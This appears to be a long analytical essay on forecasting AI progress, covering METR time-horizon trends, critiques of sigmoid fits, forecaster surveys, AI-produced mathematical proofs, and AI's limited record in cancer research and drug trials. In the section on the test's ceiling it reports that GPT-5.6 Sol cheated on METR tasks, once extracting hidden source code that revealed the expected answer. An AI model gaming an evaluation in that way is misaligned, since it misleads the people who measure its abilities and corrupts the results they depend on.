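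The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. Before METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, it estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days. With the new tasks, the estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. So part of the apparent speed-up between the old and new estimates comes from the change in tasks.

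These differences greatly affect forecasts. For example, before AI can complete a task that takes a person a month of work, about 167 hours, the horizon has to grow from 12 hours in February 2026 by a factor of 13.9, or 3.8 doublings.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | May 2027 |
| 131 days | 7-fold | June 2027 |
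| 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 |

Opus 4.6's true horizon, the starting point for these projections, is also uncertain. With a four-month doubling time, a true horizon of 66 hours would move the date to July 2026, and one of 5.3 hours would move it to October 2027. Farmer and Lafond also found that forecast errors grow the further ahead a forecast looks. Still, even the slowest trend in the table implies month-long software tasks within two years of Opus 4.6's release, if it continues.

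### The Wharton sigmoid

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) questions whether the trend will continue. The three University of Pennsylvania researchers fitted a sigmoid to METR's figures for 15 leading systems. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

They also proposed a second model to explain why growth might slow, in which an AI system's horizon is the product of two abilities. Its base ability comes from training on large amounts of text, and its reasoning ability comes from later training to work through a problem in steps, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each ability follows its own sigmoid, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. In this model, reasoning kept the horizon rising after base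 ability began to level off, but progress would stall without another advance of similar size.

According to a theorem in the paper, the product of *k* sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially before the first inflection, in proportion to e^(*kx*), where *x* is time. Each sigmoid stops contributing to growth after it passes its inflection. With three sigmoids, the growth rate is about 3 at first, then 2, then 1, and it approaches zero after the last inflection. Together, several technologies that each level off can therefore sustain rapid growth for a long time before it ends.

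But the theorem also implies that growth can only slow down. The logarithm of a sigmoid always bends downwards, so the logarithm of a product of sigmoids does too. METR's doubling times have got shorter, which a simple product of sigmoids can't reproduce. The fitted model can, because it adds reasoning partway through as a factor that multiplies existing ability. The theorem therefore illustrates well how an exponential could end, but it is weak evidence that METR's trend is ending.

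### Why fitting hours gives a different answer from fitting logarithms

METR had also considered a sigmoid and reported an inflection far in the future. The main reason to distrust the Wharton date is that Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon.

Suppose a curve gives 8 minutes for a system whose horizon is 4 minutes, and 180 minutes for one whose horizon is 160. Measured in minutes, the errors are 4 and 20, so after squaring, the second counts 25 times as much as the first. On a logarithmic scale, the first error is one doubling and the second is about a sixth of one, so after squaring, the first counts about 35 times as much as the second.

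A curve fitted to time horizons in minutes or hours depends almost entirely on the last few systems and is barely affected by the earlier growth from seconds to minutes. The horizons of these recent systems rose nearly in a straight line during 2025, as the middle of a sigmoid does.

Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. The confidence intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 both extend about a factor of two above and below the estimate, although GPT-5's horizon is 60 times as long. An error of four minutes is therefore large for GPT-4 but trivial for GPT-5.

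We can also test the sigmoid against later systems. On the older set of tasks that Ge and colleagues used, METR measured 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July. The curve should therefore pass through roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so this curve's ceiling is about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

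Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 289 minutes on the same tasks in December 2025, but the Wharton data stopped at a system released in November. That score alone didn't refute the curve, because the score's confidence interval extended down to 110 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, with an estimate of about 12 hours and a lower bound of 5.3 hours. METR had changed some tasks by then, but this had raised recent estimates by at most 55%, far too little to explain a result more than three times the ceiling. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists the paper first among examples of people wrongly expecting a trend to level off.

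The two-part model did a little better because it projected that reasoning would keep improving quickly until mid-2026. But its forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026, and both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview exceeded that trend.

Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are. They acknowledged that they had tested their models only on the data used to fit them, that the models had more adjustable parameters than METR's, and that nobody had validated the assumption that base and reasoning abilities multiply. They also warned that it was unfair to compare the errors of curves fitted on different scales.

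Passing one predicted ceiling doesn't prove that growth will stay exponential, because anyone can refit the sigmoid with a higher ceiling. METR gives this as a reason not to fit sigmoids, since small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings when the data cover only the early part of the curve.

In the title of a February 2026 post that Nguyen and Fithian cite, Jonas Moss claimed more broadly that METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories. A simple calculation makes this plausible. If we start from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, a 196-day doubling time predicts a horizon of 7 hours for Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, and an 89-day doubling time predicts 9.6 hours. Both are inside Opus 4.6's confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. After a year, the predictions would be 19 hours and 92 hours, which are easy to tell apart in principle. But both exceed 16 hours, above which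 METR considers measurements with this set of tasks unreliable.

### How long a trend should last when nobody understands it

If the data can't settle the matter, a forecaster needs some default. Alexander's default, that a poorly understood trend will last about as long again as it has already lasted, follows from assuming that we are observing it at a random moment in its life. If the trend has lasted *T* years and will last *L* years in total, then *T*/*L* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within *t* more years if *L* is less than *T* + *t*, and the chance of that is

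*t* / (*T* + *t*)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes *T* seven years. The trend then has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years and a 50% chance of ending within seven.

The estimate depends heavily on the trend's start date, which Alexander's rule doesn't settle. He also mentions 2017 as a possible start, which lowers the chance of the trend ending within two years to 18%. But he applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and METR's doubling time seems to have shortened in 2024. If that counts as a change, the present trend is only about two years old and has about a 50% chance of ending within another two.

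People also don't choose trends to study at random. They usually notice exponential growth after it has become impressive, which may be late in the trend. In protein structure prediction, the overall score had been flat for 14 years by 2016, so the rule would have given a 12.5% chance that the flat period would end within two years. AlphaFold ended it in that time. One event with those odds doesn't discredit the rule, but DeepMind's decision to work on the problem was better evidence of a coming change than the trend's age.

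Evidence about what drives AI progress should therefore count for more than this default, but that evidence is mixed. The post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning much faster than its total budget while that spending is a small part of the budget, but not once it is a large part.

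There is also evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. An 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

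### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Most forecasts of the next points on METR's chart have been too low. For example, in January 2026 Ajeya Cotra of Planned Obsolescence, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The best at the time was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, so her forecast would be right only if the horizon doubled just once in the remaining ten months. Cotra treats the Opus 4.6 figure as only a rough estimate.

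A larger group made a similar mistake about the 80% time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

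The same survey asked when an AI would succeed at 80% of tasks that take people eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Mythos Preview's horizon of 3.1 hours would have to double less than one and a half times to reach eight hours. That would happen by October 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, and by early 2027 even if it doubles every 196 days. A forecast of 2030 therefore implies that the trend will slow sharply or that the Mythos figure is much too high. Both are possible, but forecasters who expected the trend to slow have a poor record so far.

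### Whether an hour means the same thing all along the scale

METR's curve treats every doubling of task length as the same increase in difficulty. In October 2026 the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested that assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They kept most of METR's approach but replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that could rise faster in some places than in others but never fall.

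The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for an AI than one that takes three minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

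A flexible curve always fits the data used to draw it at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested theirs on tasks not used to fit it. They divided the tasks into 79 families, fitted their models on four-fifths of the families and predicted results on the rest. Their models were more accurate than a version of METR's method on all 12 of their accuracy measures. The improvement came mostly from systems of GPT-4's generation, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, all the methods gave nearly the same results.

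The finding casts doubt on translating AI ability into human time, but the steady rise in ability on these software tasks still looks real. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and the resulting points almost coincided with METR's after rescaling. They warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty may flatten or steepen again beyond the longest tasks now available. If week-long tasks were barely harder for AI than day-long ones, the horizon could jump without much gain in ability, and if they were much harder, it could stall while ability kept growing.

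Lewis (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmarks can usually show which of two systems is better, but not how much better. If he is right, whether progress is exponential depends on the scale someone chooses. METR tries to find a scale with a practical meaning by using the time tasks take humans, but this works only where human time predicts whether an AI will succeed.

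On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes a person is a good overall predictor of whether an AI can do it. But METR found only a weak relationship for tasks that involve understanding videos. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Mertens and colleagues also found a weak relationship in April 2026 across a broad range of economically useful work. In such work, knowing that a task takes a person four hours doesn't help much in predicting whether an AI can do it, so a 50% time horizon is hard to interpret even if someone calculates one.

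METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields, including self-driving cars and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons in two fields both double every seven months, but one is a hundred times shorter, AI is nearly four years behind in that field.

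### The ceiling of the test

METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, it needs many tasks that the system fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the lengths of the other 26.

The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how bad the problem has become. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

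- about 11 hours if each attempt to cheat counts as a failure, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours;
- about 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the doubling time is four months.

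Adding harder tasks is slow and expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. If horizons double every four months, spending a million dollars to extend a test from 16 hours to 32 keeps it useful for only four more months.

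METR released an update in November 2026 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that progress is fast and increasingly hard to measure. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the systems did worse on work that needs judgement. For instance, Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

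### Software tasks at work

Some evidence now comes from AI companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Several months earlier, Mythos Preview had reached an 80% success rate on METR tasks of about three hours. The comparison is rough because the systems differ and OpenAI estimates the task lengths itself. A three-hour task at OpenAI may also be harder than a three-hour task in METR's set. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and the people it times are new to them, while an employee who knows the project may finish an equivalent job much sooner.

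Naam calculates from company data that the 80% time horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

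OpenAI's figures at lower success rates are more encouraging. In March its agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The length of task they could do at a given, fairly low success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. The trend may well carry over to real software work, but from a much lower starting point and with slower gains in reliability.

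Performance also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A single time horizon for "research" would hide this difference, even if it covered only one company's work.

### What software-task length says about laboratory science

Some cancer research involves writing software to compare tumour genomes, analyse microscope images and simulate how molecules bind. METR's trend is reasonably good evidence that AI will do more of this work, including longer tasks, within a year or two. This would count as help with research, the first of the five outcome stages.

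The horizon may understate how useful AI can be for some of these jobs. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, because people or AI systems could work on them in parallel. Checking 1,000 molecules separately is work of this kind, so a system with a one-hour horizon could do a large amount of it.

Laboratory experiments differ from the tasks METR uses to test AI. METR lists several ways its tasks are easier than real work, as Witkin recounts. A program can score every answer, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few are badly set back by a single mistake. A laboratory may have only one sample of a patient's tumour, and one contaminated dish can waste a month. An AI that fails half the time is still useful for writing software if a test quickly catches the failures, but it is much less useful for an experiment that takes months to reveal a mistake.

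AI companies also have less to train on when answers are hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works well in those fields because a computer can check answers automatically. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. For example, it may take years of experiments to find out whether a protein drives a particular cancer.

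Human working time also leaves out waiting. Suppose testing a possible drug target takes 160 hours of a biologist's work spread over 40 weeks, mostly because tumours take time to grow in mice. METR's scale would count this as a 160-hour task, or four weeks of full-time work. An AI and a robot that did all the work instantly would save at most four of the 40 weeks. Saving more time would require running fewer, better-chosen experiments, and METR's newer tasks suggest AI still lacks the kind of judgement needed to choose them.

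A better forecast for laboratory science would need its own series of measurements. Researchers could time biologists on several hundred tasks, from reading a gel to planning a year of experiments, and record which ones successive AI systems could complete. They would first need to check whether human time predicts AI success in biology, since Mertens and colleagues found that it often doesn't in other work. If it does in biology, researchers could use a few years of results to tell whether the horizon there is growing as fast as the one in software, and how far behind it is.

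## AI results in mathematics, biology and cancer research since 2025

If rising scores reflect an ability to do research, discoveries should follow, and in mathematics they have. Between August and November 2026, AI systems produced proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, and computers confirmed several of them. In cancer research, the best-known AI results still concern the effects of drugs on cells in a dish. Much of the difference arises because checking an answer takes longer in cancer research than in mathematics.

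### The FrontierMath Erdős problems

AI discoveries are easy to miscount. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found published work that Bloom had missed. Finding existing solutions helps research, but it isn't a new discovery by AI.

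Bloom has since helped to build a stricter test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 problems that Bloom chose from 652 unsolved ones for their interest and difficulty. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms, so nobody has to read the proof to know that it is valid.

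In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each AI system gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access, only a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. In August 2026, nobody knew a solution to any of the problems, so the systems could not have learned one in training.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and that four other leading systems solved none. Astra had a nearly perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems have known answers, yet it failed at almost all of these important open problems. Part of the gap comes from having to write the proof in Lean, which can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines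 long.

Epoch AI also let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting every attempt, it solved five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

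The successful attempts were cheap, but most of the money went on failed ones. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt and failed every attempt at most of the others.

AI companies rarely publish their failures, which makes their results look cheaper than they were. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find its ten solutions at roughly $2,000. That figure apparently leaves out the cost of problems on which the model made no progress.

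By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a batch of proofs that OpenAI released that month. This count includes anyone's solution, whatever it cost, so it isn't a benchmark score. But Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of this calibre before August. A forecast for the next two months based on Astra's 3% would have been far too low.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

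A week after Epoch AI published those scores, OpenAI announced a much more famous result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether the equations ever let a fluid that starts out smooth reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that they do if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official wording of the problem allows.

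The work took an unreleased model 88 hours, with about 10,000 copies running at once in the group that succeeded. Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check a Lean proof. OpenAI's staff launched the effort after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of the prize problems. They told separate groups of agents to look for a proof or a disproof, and passed useful ideas between the groups.

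Mathematicians were already close to solving the problem. Martin Hairer, who works on related equations, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected it to be the next of the seven to be solved. The result is therefore strong evidence that AI can finish hard mathematics quickly, but weaker evidence that it can pick a promising problem or open up a new field.

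Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). OpenAI denies this, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

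According to NPR, mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have learned very little from its 166 pages. The main reason to trust the result is the Lean check, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof is not a translation of the written one. In one place, the written proof's estimate requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five, so the written estimate is stronger than the one the computer verified.

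In a school-level example from Bastounis and colleagues, a user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. ChatGPT replaced this with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned valid Lean code. The code proved the theorem, but the user's argument was still wrong.

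Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. We can therefore be fairly confident in the theorem but less confident in the paper, which is the part other mathematicians would want to build on.

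### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about one in eleven. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the other problems were. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has called on OpenAI to publish them.

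A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one of them also undermined the other two. It revised 14 more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the 722 released, but the share with errors this serious could be higher, since outsiders had barely begun to read the rest. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

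Checking the manuscripts has been much slower than writing them. Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof in late November. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects some unverified proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

Correct results are also not always important. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of progress, as is von Eschenbach's count of cancer papers.

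### From Yang–Mills to the Riemann hypothesis

Later that month OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another Millennium Prize Problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and mathematicians want proof that it is logically sound. Five outside physicists checked whether the model's Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. By then OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

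Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work. They already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments so well. A remarkable intellectual achievement can make little practical difference, so a mathematical breakthrough does not by itself show that cures are near.

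On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, which he had worked on with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he steered the work towards a version of the problem he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in those parts of the argument.

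The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. Yet the organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its mathematical library, certified it within a day, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. They ran several independent checking programs, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in all of them. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that such checks have to answer:

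- Does the formal statement match the original problem?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Mathematical claims that a computer has not fully checked still take a long time to verify. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours, but mathematicians were still working through it days later, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

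Alpöge and Buckmaster also released a 79-page Navier–Stokes proof that day, which is stronger than OpenAI's because it needs no outside force. Two days later, nobody outside their team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The proof relies partly on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

These results make it hard to argue that AI can only rearrange what people already know. It is less clear how far its ability to produce new knowledge extends. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the abilities needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis are of little use outside mathematics and programming.

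### Laboratory findings in cancer and biology

Piper (2026), in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, asks what evidence there is that AI has sped up science so far. She recalls a widely shared but fraudulent paper by an MIT doctoral student, which claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they had an AI tool. The genuine results in cancer research are more modest.

One of the best-known results comes from C2S-Scale, a language model that Google and Yale University presented in October 2025. The model takes a list of a cell's genes, ordered by activity, and processes it much as it would a sentence. The researchers used it to look for ways to make tumours more visible to the immune system. Immune cells recognise a tumour cell by protein fragments on its surface, and many tumours display too few.

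The researchers wanted a drug that would increase this display only where a weak immune signal, a small amount of the protein interferon, was already present. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without that signal, and its predicted hits included silmitasertib. The team tested the prediction on human cells of a type absent from the training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on the display and a low dose of interferon had a small effect, but together they raised it by about 50%.

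This finding was confirmed in the laboratory, and two features of the test make it somewhat more convincing. The prediction came before the experiment, and it was specific enough to fail, because the drug had to work in combination but not alone. But the experiment measured only what cells displayed, not whether immune cells then killed them or whether a tumour shrank. One confirmed prediction also isn't enough to estimate the model's success rate. Researchers would need to test a large set of its predictions and report all the failures, as Epoch AI did with Astra.

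Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Researchers asked it which existing drugs might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. Specialists reviewed its suggestions and chose which to test, and several of the drugs reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. This too is a laboratory-confirmed finding, though the specialists deserve part of the credit. It is also an early one, since many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish prove useless or harmful in patients.

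A repurposed drug can reach a trial sooner than a new molecule because doctors may already know a good deal about its safety. Researchers still have to show that it helps patients with the new disease.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, Anthropic may have overstated Claude's contribution, even if the biology is sound. OpenAI's staff made a similar overstatement when GPT-5 found old solutions to Erdős problems. To settle who deserves credit, outsiders would need a full record of what people had told Claude before it contributed. Either way, the finding concerns basic biology, and nobody has yet turned it into a treatment.

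### Why proofs arrive faster than biological findings

An AI system can be wrong most of the time and still make discoveries, provided that someone can cheaply discard its mistakes. Suppose each attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *k*, and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed. The average cost of a success is then

(*c* + *k*) / *p*

Each of Astra's attempts on the Erdős problems cost up to $300, and about 3% succeeded in the benchmark run, so each solved problem cost up to about $10,000. Running the checker cost almost nothing. If an AI proposed causes of a cancer at the same cost and success rate, but testing each proposal took a $20,000 laboratory experiment, the cost would rise to about $677,000 for each correct proposal.

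Running more experiments is easier than getting results sooner. If a test takes eight weeks, a laboratory can run many at once, but it can complete only about six in a year if each builds on the last. By contrast, OpenAI's agents worked through the Navier–Stokes problem in less than four days, passing intermediate results to one another.

An experiment also gives a less certain answer than the proof checker Lean, for which Epoch AI expects false positives to be exceedingly rare. Suppose that 3% of an AI's proposals are true, and that an experiment detects 80% of the true ones but wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it would confirm 24 that are true and about 49 that are false, so two-thirds of the apparent discoveries would be mistakes. Further experiments can identify these mistakes, but they take more time and money.

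A more fundamental difference is that the axioms and definitions already contain the information needed to prove a theorem, so a system with enough ability and computing power can find a proof without experiments. In cancer research, finding out which protein keeps a tumour alive depends on measurements. If existing measurements don't contain the answer, reasoning about them won't reveal it, though it may suggest what to measure next.

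AI could still narrow the gap by making better proposals. If it raised the share of true proposals from 3% to 30%, the cost in the example would fall from $677,000 to $68,000. The same test would then confirm 240 true proposals for every 35 false ones, so nearly nine in ten confirmed findings would be right. This is the most promising use of a model like C2S-Scale, which can compare thousands of drugs before any lab work begins.

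### Open-ended research and work at the bench

Better proposals require judging which ideas deserve a proper test, and the evidence that AI can do this is less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full web access. They could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. The researchers who had spent months on the questions graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference.

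Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6, but the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Forecasters had again underestimated AI on technical work, as 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would meet the harder standard of earning at least a weak acceptance.

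The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human researchers had first considered, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither agent spent half of its budget for model use. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

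In cancer research, the same habit could lead an agent to abandon a good drug target after one underpowered experiment. The agent might never return to it, and nobody would notice the loss.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. But the agents did produce a few minor findings that interested the graders, and stronger systems have appeared since, so the mid-2026 results don't establish a limit on what agents will be able to do.

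In a randomised trial reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices with the manual work of science. They assigned 153 novices to do biology tasks in a physical laboratory, either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. About 5% of the people with AI completed the core series of tasks, against about 7% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

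Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a useful benefit. In one of the individual tasks, growing cells, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the other group succeeded, a difference close to statistical significance. Professional cancer biologists also have the manual skills that novices lack, and they might gain more from advice about what to try. The trial is better evidence for the narrower conclusion that knowing the steps of an experiment is different from being able to carry them out, and that in 2025 a chatbot's instructions did not reliably make up for lack of practice.

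## AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

A drug that changes tumour cells in a dish, such as the one C2S-Scale picked out, has yet to go through most of its testing. By 2026 companies were testing more than a hundred AI-enabled drugs in people, so there is now some evidence on how these drugs compare with others. It is fairly encouraging about their safety but much less so about their effectiveness.

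### From a target to an approved drug

Getting from a target to a molecule ready for human trials usually takes more than five years, according to the website DistilINFO. The table shows the stages that follow. The trial durations and the FDA's success rates come from AIAIAI.FYI, and the other rates are averages that the American trade group BIO calculated for 2011 to 2020.

| Step | Duration | Share that moves on (FDA) | Share that moves on (BIO) |
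|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | several months | about 70% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | several months to 2 years | about 33% | 29% |
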